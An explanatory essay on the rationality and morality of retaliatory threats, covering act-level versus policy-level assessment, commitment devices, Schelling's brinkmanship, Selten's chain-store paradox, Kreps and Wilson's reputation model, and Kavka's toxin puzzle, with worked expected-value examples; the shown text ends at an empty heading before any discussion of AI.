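# Threats to retaliate: judging the act or the policy, and whether AI commitments can be believed

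## What is a threat to retaliate, and why is it hard to believe?

A retaliatory threat is a stated intention to harm another party if it does a certain thing, even though carrying out the threat would also harm the party that made it. For example, a government might warn that it will answer a nuclear strike with its own, or an established firm might warn a newcomer that it will sell below cost if the newcomer enters the market. Both hope never to carry out their threats, since doing so would leave them worse off than they already were.

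Nuclear weapons made the subject urgent. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a position that strategists developed in the 1950s. They held that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that a serious threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons could still be rational if it was likely to be both necessary and sufficient to keep the other side from striking. The best-known form of this position was Mutual Assured Destruction. But if using the weapons would be senseless, an opponent may doubt that a sensible government would ever use them.

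### The terms

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that the act would leave them worse off. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats threats and promises as conditional moves that can serve either deterrence or compellence, which is the attempt to make someone do something they otherwise wouldn't. The philosophical debate has mostly been about deterrence.

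Deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes about the chance of suffering the sanction, as Kavka points out in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The effect of retaliation on the threatener matters to the other side only as evidence about whether the threatener will retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of pedestrians who walk against the lights on a busy street and stop trucks by stepping in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver.

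A threat is credible when its audience has good reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out. Neither sincerity nor a solemn announcement guarantees this. Schelling observes that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. A government hardly needs to announce that it will defend its own territory, but it has to work to persuade others that it would fight a ruinous war for another country's.

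A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. Most are unremarkable. A person intends to take an umbrella if it rains because an umbrella is useful in the rain. Deterrent intentions are stranger because, as Kavka notes, the reason for wanting to have one is entirely separate from any desire to act on it. The defender wants the intention because having it may prevent the attack, but may have no wish to retaliate and a strong wish not to. If the intention prevents the attack, the defender never has to act on it.

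That separation allows two ways of judging a retaliation. Act-level assessment judges it by what it will achieve from the moment of choice onward. By then the attack has happened, and the defender can no longer prevent it. Policy-level assessment judges the retaliation by the value of the standing policy that requires it, including the attacks that the policy prevents.

*Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) presents the act-level standard as the accepted view. An action is rational if the agent expects it to serve the agent's aims at least as well as any alternative, and an intention is rational if the intended action is rational. In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed judging the intention first. On his theory, if forming an intention serves the agent's aims, acting on it is also rational, even when the act taken alone makes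 things worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender faces a possible attacker only once. The defender values no attack at 10, an unanswered attack at 2, and an answered attack at 0. The chance of attack is 0.5 without a threat and 0.1 with a threat that the attacker believes.

| Outcome | Value to the defender | Chance without a threat | Chance with a threat the attacker believes |
|---|---|---|---|
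| No attack | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attack, then retaliation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 9 |

The expected value of a policy is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance. Making no threat is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Threatening, and retaliating if the threat fails, is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Under policy-level assessment, the defender should therefore threaten.

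Now suppose the attack comes anyway. The defender gets 2 if it does nothing and 0 if it retaliates, so on act-level assessment it should do nothing.

The literature uses the order of the three outcomes, which matters more than the particular numbers. In MacIntosh's version, the defender leads a superpower and ranks outcomes by the total harm to everyone. No attack is best, an attack without retaliation is second, and an attack with retaliation is worst, because retaliation would only add harm.

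To state the condition generally, let a, b and c be the values of no attack, an unanswered attack and an answered attack. Let p0 be the chance of attack without a threat and p1 the chance with one. Threatening is worth (1 − p1)a + p1c, and not threatening is worth (1 − p0)a + p0b. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging shows that threatening is the better policy when

(p0 − p1)(a − b) > p1(b − c).

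On the left, p0 − p1 is how much the threat lowers the chance of attack, and a − b is how much better off the defender is when there is no attack. On the right, p1 is the chance that the threat fails, and b − c is the defender's further loss from retaliating. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and the right side is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The difference of 3 is the gap between 9 and 6.

The example meets this condition by a wide margin. With the other numbers held fixed, threatening remains the better policy as long as it brings the chance of attack below 0.4. If the chance stays at 0.1 and retaliation becomes more destructive to the defender, its value has to fall from 0 to −30 before the two policies are equal. A threat to do something dreadful can therefore pass the policy-level test easily, because the defender multiplies the value of the dreadful outcome by a small chance.

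Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, states much the same condition in words. The initial chance of attack, the reduction in that chance and the losses from an attack must all be large enough. He adds harms that the formula leaves out, including accidental war and the psychological effects of threats on the adversary and on the people who make them. He also doubts that anyone does the sum, and reports a State Department official's remark that in all the years of talk about calculated risk he had "never seen a calculation". The figures above are also invented. They illustrate the structure of the calculation and support no conclusion about an actual arsenal.

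### How the last step undermines the policy

The figure of 9 depends on the 0.1, which depends on the attacker expecting retaliation. Suppose the attacker knows the defender's values and knows that the defender judges each act by its consequences from that moment on. The attacker can then predict that, after an attack, the defender would choose not to retaliate, because that gives it 2 and retaliating gives it 0. The attacker therefore expects no retaliation, and the announcement gives it no reason to hold back.

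Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, describes the preferences behind this result. The attacker prefers attacking without suffering retaliation. The defender most wants to avoid an attack, but if one comes it would rather not retaliate. If both are rational and know all this about each other, the defender will not deter the attacker by declaring that it intends to retaliate if attacked. Game theorists have a formal test for such cases, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be the best choice at every point of a game, including points that play is not expected to reach.

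In the example, this argument means that threatening has no benefit. If the attacker disregards the threat, the chance of attack returns to 0.5. A defender who does not retaliate if attacked then has an expected payoff of 6, the same as if it had made no threat. A defender who does retaliate has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is worse than if it had made no threat. Brams and Kilgour make a related objection to Gauthier's calculation. They believe it is sensible only when a prior commitment ensures that the retaliator will carry out its threats.

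Schelling describes the same problem without the algebra. He thought it would be hard to stop the Soviet leaders from expecting the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them another chance. He also saw that a government that could remove that expectation could threaten almost anything, because the harm it would suffer itself affects whether an opponent believes the threat but is little comfort to one who does.

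So the defender loses 3 units of expected value because others can rely on it to act sensibly after an attack. MacIntosh points out how odd it is that aversion to harm stops the people who most want to reduce harm from deterring it.

### Cases in which no puzzle arises

Many real threats avoid this difficulty. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) lists several ways they can do so, most of which amount to changing one of the numbers in the example.

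Bluffing is the most obvious alternative to a sincere threat. A defender who deceives the attacker and then does nothing if the threat fails gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, slightly more than a sincere threatener gets, so a defender whose bluffs work doesn't need a real intention to retaliate. But if an exposed bluff raises the chance of attack back to 0.5, bluffing does better than a sincere, believed threat only if the attacker sees through fewer than one bluff in sixteen. Kavka mentions several reasons why a bluff might fail. The defender may be a poor liar, the attacker may know it well, or the defender may be a group that has to decide collectively. The hypothetical nuclear power in his example fears leaks and espionage.

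Retaliation may also be automatic. If a machine will strike back regardless of what the defender wants by then, the defender's only choice is whether to install it before any attack. If the attacker knows about the machine and it works as intended, installing it is worth 9 to the defender, compared with 6 for not installing it. Act-level and policy-level assessment then both favor installing it.

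In other cases, retaliation serves a further purpose. Suppose it would destroy weapons the attacker was about to fire next, which raises the value of retaliating from 0 to 4. Retaliating is now better than doing nothing, which is worth 2. The attacker can work this out, so the threat is credible without any special effort.

Staking a reputation has a similar effect. If the defender has pledged itself so publicly that backing down would lower its payoff by 3 through lost trust, doing nothing after an attack is worth −1 and retaliating is worth 0. Staking a reputation is one kind of commitment device, which is anything that removes the option of backing down or makes backing down worse for the defender. Reputation only works as a commitment device if it matters in later dealings, so MacIntosh stipulates a single encounter.

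Lewis also includes deterrence by the fear of uncontrolled rage, and deterrence by leaving it unclear what will happen. Schelling borrows a similar example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police with explosives in his pocket. The police leave him alone because they believe he is the sort of man who would blow himself up along with them. In some situations the defender should not threaten at all, because the threat is too risky, is unlikely to succeed or would do too much damage to relations between the parties, or because a better means of dissuasion is available.

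None of this solves the original problem. Lewis replies that a critic who recommends bluffing has changed the subject to a case that was never paradoxical. Without these ways out, the defender faces paradoxical deterrence, where forming the intention to retaliate is best but carrying it out would serve no purpose. In this case, the parties meet only once, the attacker can tell a real intention from a pretended one, and the defender has no machine to act for it.

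How often such cases occur is disputed. Kavka expected few, because bluffing is generally promising, though he noted that writers on strategy often say nuclear deterrence works only if the defending nation really means to retaliate. Lewis thought that American nuclear deterrence was not such a case. Both still took the case seriously as a problem about rationality, because judgments about what to intend and what to do ordinarily agree, but here they conflict.

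MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, separates three questions this leaves open. Can a defender rationally form an intention that is best to have but harmful to act on? If so, would acting on it after an attack also be rational? And if the intention and the act must be either both rational or both irrational, does the value of the intention make retaliating rational, or does the pointlessness of retaliating make the intention irrational?

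## When is a threat credible if each act is judged on its own?

Game theorists judge each act on its own by working backward. They find the best choice at the last decision point, assume it will be made, and use it to find the best choice at the point before.

To solve the example this way, we need payoffs for the attacker. Suppose the attacker is one of three kinds. A peaceful attacker (chance 0.5) stays home even if it expects no retaliation. An opportunist (chance 0.4) gains 4 if it attacks and the defender doesn't retaliate, loses 6 if it attacks and the defender does, and gets 0 if it stays home. A determined attacker (chance 0.1) attacks whatever it expects. These chances match the earlier figures, in which half of the possible attackers attack if they expect no retaliation and a tenth attack if they expect it.

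Only the opportunist's choice depends on the threat. The opportunist foresees that the defender would do nothing after an attack, so it attacks and gets 4 rather than 0.

### Subgame perfection

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Two equilibria matter here if the defender knows that it faces the opportunist. In one, the opportunist attacks and the defender does nothing. In the other, the defender's strategy is to retaliate against any attack, and the opportunist does not attack. The second is an equilibrium because the defender gets 10 when there is no attack, and planning to retaliate does not reduce that payoff if it never has to carry out the plan.

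The threat works in the second equilibrium only because the opportunist expects a move that the defender would not make. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, find the same pair of equilibria in a game between an established firm and a newcomer. They call the equilibrium with deterrence "imperfect" because the firm would lose by fighting once the newcomer has entered.

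Subgame perfection removes such equilibria. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the test in 1965, according to the online library Econlib. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that starts at a single decision point and includes everything that can follow it. In the example, the subgame after an attack contains one decision, and retaliating is the wrong choice there. The only equilibrium left is the one in which the opportunist attacks.

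When the example includes all three kinds of attacker again, the deterring strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium. The determined attacker attacks a tenth of the time, so the defender sometimes has to carry out its threat. The defender would do better by bluffing, as long as the other attackers expect retaliation.

This result depends on the defender's options, the payoffs, and what the attacker believes about both. Someone who accepts the act-level standard can therefore make a threat credible by changing one of these.

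### Binding oneself in advance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) made commitment central to the theory of bargaining. A party can gain by giving up some of its freedom if the other side sees it do so. The usual illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Its soldiers now have to fight, and an enemy who was counting on them to retreat has to reconsider.

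If the defender in the example removes its option of doing nothing, the opportunist would get −6 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it does not attack. As with the retaliating machine, the defender gains 3 in expected value, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3 for a device that removes the option.

The defender could instead keep the option of backing down but attach a penalty to it, as it does when it stakes its reputation. Any penalty above 2 is enough. Raising it further does not hurt the defender, because a defender that retaliates never incurs the penalty. A large penalty is safer than a small one if the attacker is unsure how much the defender dislikes retaliating.

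Both methods require the attacker to learn of the commitment before deciding whether to attack. They also require that the defender cannot undo the commitment at only a small loss. If the defender could cancel a penalty of 10 by accepting a loss of 1, it would do so after an attack, and the opportunist would expect that. Automatic launch systems are an attempt to meet this second requirement.

A defender who judges each act on its own can consistently adopt a commitment device, because adopting it can still prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, the device has either removed the defender's choice or given the defender a new reason to retaliate.

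### Leaving something to chance

A commitment to certain disaster may be hard to arrange and is frightening to live with. Schelling also proposed threatening to create a risk of disaster. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration, in which two climbers roped together beside a crevasse are arguing. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would take them both down.

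Let q be the chance that an attack leads to retaliation that neither side can then stop. The opportunist's expected payoff from attacking is

4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q,

which is negative when q is above 0.4. So a risk a little over 40% deters the opportunist as well as certain retaliation does. In general, if the attacker gains g from an unanswered attack and loses l from an answered one, the risk has to exceed g/(g + l). If the opportunist stood to lose 396 instead of 6, a risk just over 1% would be enough. This is why the approach appealed to people thinking about nuclear weapons, where the loss would be enormous.

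The smaller risk also leaves the defender better off when the determined attacker attacks anyway. With a risk of 0.4, the defender gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 on average, compared with 0 if retaliation is certain. The policy's overall expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 9.12, slightly more than the 9 from a certain threat.

But the chance has to be real. If the defender announces that it will toss a coin and retaliate on heads, it will prefer to ignore the coin when heads comes up, and the opportunist will know this. The risk has to come from something the defender cannot control once the crisis begins, such as an accident, a misread warning or a local commander acting alone. The defender must then try to control how likely the outcome is without controlling whether it happens, which may be difficult in practice.

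### Reputation and the chain store

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) showed that, in a simple model, the prospect of further encounters does not make a defender's threats credible. That prospect seems to offer an easier way to gain credibility, since the defender can retaliate now, at a loss, to discourage later attackers.

A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each can see what happened in the earlier towns. The store can respond to an entry by accommodating the newcomer or by starting a price war that hurts both.

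Suppose the defender in the example meets 20 opportunists in the same way. If it never retaliates and all of them attack, it gets 20 × 2 = 40. If it retaliates against the first three and this deters the other 17, it gets 3 × 0 + 17 × 10 = 170, so retaliating early seems much better.

Reasoning backward starts at the twentieth encounter, where retaliating can't deter any later opportunist, so the defender does nothing and the last opportunist attacks. Retaliating at the nineteenth wouldn't affect the twentieth, so the defender has no reason to retaliate there either. The nineteenth opportunist can see this and attacks too. The same argument applies to each earlier encounter, back to the first. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 opportunists attack, and the defender never retaliates and gets 40.

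Selten called the conflict between this result and plausible behavior "disturbing". He thought that explaining how people behave would take a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) notes that the model can leave out many features of real markets because it addresses the abstract question of whether a monopolist can rationally deter competitors with threats.

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what they know. In their version of the game, the newcomers think there is a small chance that the established firm is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than give way. The firm knows whether it is strong or "weak", but the newcomers can judge only by what it does.

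A weak firm now has a reason to fight, because fighting leaves others thinking it might be strong. If it gives way once, everyone learns that it is weak, and every later newcomer enters.

Once the payoffs are rescaled, the 20 opportunists fit this model exactly, so Kreps and Wilson's formulas show how likely a strong defender must be for each opportunist to stay home.

| Encounters left, including this one | Chance of a strong defender needed to deter |
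|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.064 |
| 5 | about 0.01 |
| 8 | about 0.0007 |

As in the calculation about shared risk, it takes a 40% chance of retaliation to deter the last opportunist. Each additional encounter multiplies the requirement by 0.4, because an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at most 0.4. If the defender then retaliates anyway, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities on evidence) multiplies the chance that the defender is strong by at least 2.5. That can't happen many times before the chance is high enough to deter everyone who is left.

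Suppose the opportunists initially think there is a 10% chance that the defender is strong. The first 18 stay home. The nineteenth attacks, and a weak defender has a one in six chance of retaliating. If it retaliates, the estimated chance that it is strong rises from 10% to 40%, and the last opportunist is indifferent between attacking and staying home. A weak defender expects 18 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 184 in total, compared with 40 when everyone knew it was weak. Even if the opportunists initially put the chance at only one in a thousand, the first 13 would stay home.

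Kreps and Wilson report a similar figure. With their payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps newcomers out while more than ten encounters remain. They credit Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) with first tracing the paradox to the model's lack of uncertainty. Rosenthal wanted players to assign their own probabilities to every later choice and then work backward from those.

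Kreps and Wilson report a suggestion by Paul Milgrom that reputation can deter entry even when every newcomer knows the firm is weak, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. The firm might then fight to preserve its reputation with the others, and each newcomer has to allow for that. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) works out precise arguments of this kind. Selten's backward reasoning requires the firm's weakness to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Kreps and Wilson consider this a very strong assumption about real life.

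Their result requires the defender to care enough about the future. With the payoffs in the example, a weak defender would give in at the first attack if it valued each encounter at less than a fifth of the one before. The result also requires that opportunists not see retaliation as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson found another equilibrium in which newcomers do see it that way, and ruled it out by requiring that fighting never make a firm look weaker.

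A reputation can also lead to the fights it is supposed to prevent. When Kreps and Wilson extended their model so that each firm was unsure of the other's payoffs, both had a reputation to protect. Each might keep fighting, hoping the other would give up first, even if both would almost certainly lose from it in the short run.

In a single encounter, repetition can't magnify the doubt, so to be deterred, the opportunist would have to start out believing there was at least a 40% chance that the defender would rather retaliate. Someone who has watched the defender closely is unlikely to believe that.

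### Zagare's charge against classical deterrence theory

The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, argues that much of the Cold War literature never met the standard it claimed to use. He criticizes the game of Chicken, which many strategists used to model two nuclear powers. Each state can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, the status quo continues. If only one defects, it wins and the other loses. If both defect, the result is conflict, which both rank last, below losing.

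In this game, a state that expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, so the status quo isn't a Nash equilibrium. In both equilibria where neither state randomizes its move, one state wins and the other gives way. Zagare concludes that classical theorists could explain the long peace between the superpowers only by assuming that states are rational when being deterred and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

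His alternative, developed with D. Marc Kilgour, applies Selten's test throughout and lets preferences vary. A threat is credible if the threatener would prefer to carry it out. It is capable if the other side would be worse off if it were carried out than under the status quo. In the example, the threat against the opportunist is capable but not credible. Against the determined attacker, it is neither credible nor capable, so making it believable would achieve nothing.

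Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, says that in the simplest model, where each side knows the other's preferences, deterrence succeeds if the defender's threat is both capable and credible and fails otherwise. On this account, the defender in the example can't deter the opportunist unless its own preferences change, for instance if it comes to want revenge enough to value an answered attack above 2. Zagare's definition of rationality allows this because it requires only that players do what they think will further their goals, which may be emotional or even disastrous.

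In longer games, deterrence can succeed even when neither side has a credible threat to fight. Zagare describes a game in which a challenger can make a demand, the defender can concede or resist, and the challenger can then back down or fight. If both rank a fight last, the challenger would back down when resisted, so the defender can safely resist and the challenger makes no demand. If the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails. In both versions, every planned move is one that the player would choose if the time came.

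The historical evidence for the theory is harder to assess. Zagare says that a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing supports him, because deterrence tended to fail when both sides preferred losing to conflict and to succeed when both preferred conflict to losing. His critic Fred Lawson cited the same study to support nearly the opposite conclusion. They disagree partly about whether a crisis that ends in compromise counts as successful deterrence. Zagare counts it as a success, and his reading of the cases depends on this.

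### Two replies to the charge

One reply is that nuclear powers have already committed themselves to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour argue in *Optimal Deterrence* that a threat without a prior commitment is empty and invites attack. They observe that American doctrines differed over which targets to hit, but all provided for some response to a Soviet attack, with targets selected in advance. They take the certainty of a response as given. However, a leader could still decline to use a list of targets, so the list isn't quite a commitment.

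Probability also matters in Brams and Kilgour's version of Chicken, where a state that has lost out to the other can threaten to move, with some probability, to the outcome that is worst for both. If the probability is above a certain threshold, the other state's rational response is to return to a position in which each deters the other. The threatening state suffers a temporary loss in doing this.

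The political scientist Robert Powell relies on risk more directly. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (2009), he argues that a state can use the danger of a massive nuclear attack to coerce an opponent even when both sides could destroy each other. The state would threaten to take steps that raised the risk of such an attack, rather than threaten to launch one deliberately.

If we change the example so that the attacker can still withdraw, it shows why a rational defender might take such a step. Suppose the attacker has seized some territory, and the defender can start a confrontation that carries a 50% risk of disaster for as long as the attacker stays. If the attacker withdraws at once, the danger ends and the defender gets 10. If the attacker stays, the defender gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on average. Doing nothing gives the defender 2, so it should start the confrontation if it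 thinks the chance of withdrawal is above one in nine. The opportunist would withdraw, since staying is worth 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1 to it.

So Zagare's charge is stronger against a threat of deliberate retaliation than against brinkmanship. In brinkmanship, the defender prefers to take the step because it may still achieve something. The defender doesn't have that reason to retaliate if the attack is over and can't be reversed.

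Brinkmanship doesn't reliably favor the more determined side, either. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which neither state knows how resolved the other is. In this model, the more resolved state may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (*International Organization*, 2025) models conventional wars that might escalate into nuclear ones by accident. Allowing for this risk in the model may require states to spend either more or less on conventional forces.

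In all of these proposals, the defender still chooses whatever is best from the moment of choice onward. Commitment changes its options or how much it loses by backing down. Shared risk puts part of the outcome outside its control, reputation depends on what others believe about it, and in Zagare's theory its preferences determine whether it would retaliate. A defender who can change none of these, and whose attacker knows this, gets an expected value of 6. Gauthier, who rejects the act-level standard, thinks even this defender can rationally retaliate, and so can get the 9.

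## Can it be rational to intend a retaliation that would be irrational?

A defender could also try for the 9 without accepting Gauthier's theory. Kavka and Lewis agree with Gauthier that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, but they think retaliating would still be wrong.

"Right" can mean either rational or moral here. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thinks the two meanings coincide when a person's ends are good and urgent enough, because pursuing them irrationally would then be immoral too. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), points out that a government that wants revenge and cares nothing for foreigners could retaliate rationally and still do something monstrous. To make the two meanings coincide, he stipulates that the defender doesn't want revenge for its own sake and knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons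 for it.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In 1978, Kavka gave the name Special Deterrent Situation to the circumstances that produce the conflict. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes that:

1. It probably has to intend to harm innocent people if a certain offense occurs, because otherwise it can't prevent that offense, which would be extremely harmful and unjust.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the offense.
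3. The offense and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense or less.
4. If the offense occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Comparing the two harms leaves out how likely each is. In 1987, Kavka instead required that a utilitarian calculation, which weighs the benefits and harms to everyone, substantially favor having the intention. This requirement is closer to the inequality in the worked example, which includes those probabilities.

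He also needs the moral assumption that people should do whatever is most useful when an enormous amount is at stake. To make it acceptable to non-utilitarians too, he limits it to cases where the aim is to prevent harm, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately could accept this, because forming the intention to retaliate kills nobody and will probably never lead to a killing.

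It follows that the defender should form the intention, although acting on it would be wrong. That contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up. A man on his way to commit a murder seems as bad as a murderer, even if the victim dies of a heart attack before he arrives. Conditional intentions seem no better, since someone who has resolved to kill his neighbor at the next insult deserves no credit if the neighbor stays polite.

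Kavka's explanation is that intentions usually matter only because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone acting on it. These effects matter most in a Special Deterrent Situation, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle doesn't account for them.

It is also unclear whether a good person could form the intention at all. The defender knows there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she doesn't treat them as conclusive reasons for her, she isn't morally good. If she does, but is still disposed to retaliate, she isn't rational. She could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thinks this would only be an attempt to form the intention. A vengeful person could form it. So there are right acts that rational and good people can't perform, which conflicts with the Right-Good Principle, the idea that an act is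 right if and only if a good person would do it in the same situation.

A good defender who wants to do the right thing therefore has to become a worse person. Kavka imagines her going through some reeducation that leaves her caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Her future self then fills the role that a retaliating machine or a vengeful deputy could have filled. Changing herself in this way violates the Virtue Preservation Principle, under which it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose.

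The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because a person whose sacrifice was justified would be keeping her integrity. Kavka answers that the defender sacrifices hers by doing something right today that makes her a worse person later.

An attempt to corrupt herself would probably fail, but that isn't a reason to bluff instead, because she can do both and fall back on the bluff if she remains good. Kavka also considers a defender who is already vengeful enough to intend retaliation. If the attack would be disastrous, this defender shouldn't try to reform. Kavka suggests that the nuclear powers may be in this position.

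### The case for keeping the Wrongful Intentions Principle

The philosopher Anthony Kenny rejects the first of the two verdicts. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), he argues that adding a condition can make a wrongful intention acceptable only if the act would be legitimate once the condition was met. A judge may intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because imprisoning convicted people is legitimate. If killing a city's population is wrong in all circumstances, it is wrong to intend it under any condition. Kenny thinks the same is true of merely being willing to do it, since calling an act absolutely wrong means that it isn't an option.

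Kenny also discusses the defense that a successful threat prevents the situation in which it would be carried out. He endorses Bishop B. C. Butler's reply that no one can intend to respond to a situation they are certain will never arise. If deterrence were certain to succeed, there would be no wrongful intention, but nobody has that certainty.

Kavka replies that success doesn't have to be certain, only likely enough given how bad the offense and the retaliation would be. He complains that Kenny just repeats the principle and gives no reason why anything less than certainty would make the intention wrong.

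Kavka also thinks that other defenders of the principle pick examples that are too easy. The philosopher James Sterba describes a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman expects you to pay and hopes he won't have to shoot, but his intention is plainly wrong. Kavka changes the example so that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it at once for an operation to save his child's life. The example then has the features of a Special Deterrent Situation, and it is much less clear that forming the intention is wrong.

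An absolutist could still condemn the desperate father, so the example won't persuade everyone. But Kavka denies only that it was wrong to form the intention. He concedes that there is something morally wrong with the intention itself and with the person who has it.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Kavka published a simpler case, with no enemy and no innocent victims, as "The Toxin Puzzle" in the journal *Analysis*. As he restates it in 1987, some people offer you a million dollars for having a certain intention when midnight comes. You must intend to swallow a toxin the next afternoon, although it would leave you badly ill for a day. You believe the offer and believe that they can tell what you really intend. They will pay you tomorrow morning, before it is time to drink.

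You would gladly be sick for a day in return for a million dollars. But the million is for intending to drink the toxin. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You know this at midnight, so you also know that in the afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.

You could give yourself a reason to drink the toxin by betting a friend a large sum that you will. That bet would be a commitment device, and the puzzle is whether you could intend to drink the toxin without one.

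A defender can hope that the attack never comes, but in Kavka's toxin puzzle the afternoon for drinking the toxin is certain to arrive. The difficulty must therefore arise because the reasons for having the intention are not reasons for doing what you intend, rather than because the intention is conditional. Kavka holds that fully rational people can't intend to act against the balance of their reasons, so they can't form this intention while remaining fully rational.

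Kavka also uses the puzzle against Gauthier. Suppose you manage to form the intention and bank the money. Kavka thinks it would surely not be rational to drink the toxin now. If so, an intention can be rational to form and irrational to carry out, and he sees no reason why deterrent intentions should be different. This argument persuades only someone who agrees that drinking would be irrational. Someone who assesses whole plans could reply that the plan to drink has left you far richer than any other plan would have.

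### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man for whom it is rational to make himself irrational. A robber orders the man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. The robber's threats now have no effect on what the man does, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out and would do best to leave before the police arrive.

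Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is irrational, even though taking the drug has good results. Kavka likewise concludes that in some Special Deterrent Situations, it would be rational for a rational defender to try to become less rational.

Gauthier argued that retaliating must be rational because people who are disposed to retaliate do better. Kavka replied by imagining an eccentric billionaire who gives a fortune to everyone with a certain irrational trait. It might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but the money wouldn't make the trait or the resulting acts rational.

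The drug wears off within minutes, and the robber can plainly see its effects. A defender, however, might have to stay vengeful for as long as the danger lasted, and would need some way to show the attacker that the change was real. The longer the new disposition lasted, the more often it could do harm.

### Lewis's answer to the charge of inconsistency

Gauthier thought it was inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy but reject the actions it requires. Lewis disagreed, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, and that the defender should form the intention but not retaliate.

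Gauthier and Lewis mean the same thing by "irrational". Gauthier explained that calling an action irrational means it shouldn't be performed, and Lewis accepts this. Lewis admits that an action that should be performed might cause one that shouldn't. He finds this sad, but it isn't a contradiction.

In a footnote, Lewis raises a better argument on Gauthier's behalf. An intention seems to combine beliefs and desires about one's own future actions, so the defender can't form one just by saying "I shall." She would have to acquire a desire that would motivate her to retaliate, and retaliating would satisfy that desire. So whenever it was rational to implant the intention, it would also be rational to act on it.

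Lewis replies that acting on such a desire is rational only in a minimal sense if the desire doesn't fit with the person's other desires. If you gave yourself a craving for the toxin, drinking it would satisfy the craving but none of your other desires. Retaliating would likewise satisfy a defender's implanted desire for revenge without serving her desires taken as a whole.

This reply depends on what makes a desire fully one's own. On Zagare's theory, a defender who wanted revenge enough would be rational to retaliate. Lewis can reject this conclusion as long as the desire for revenge conflicts with everything else the defender cares about. If she came to endorse that desire and arranged her other aims around it, it would be much harder to say that retaliating failed to serve her desires as a whole, but the case would also no longer be paradoxical.

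Gauthier also objected that separate verdicts leave us without a single assessment of the person who forms the intention and then acts on it. Kavka sees nothing incoherent in this, since the person is rational when she sets out to change herself and partly irrational afterward. Lewis thinks good and bad are more likely to be mixed in the same person all along. If American deterrence were paradoxical, missile crews would be protecting their country as well as possible while standing ready to commit a pointless massacre. Lewis would praise them for protecting the country and condemn them for their readiness to commit the massacre. He sees no need for an overall verdict, which he leaves to people who believe in a last judgment.

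### Could a fully rational defender keep the intention?

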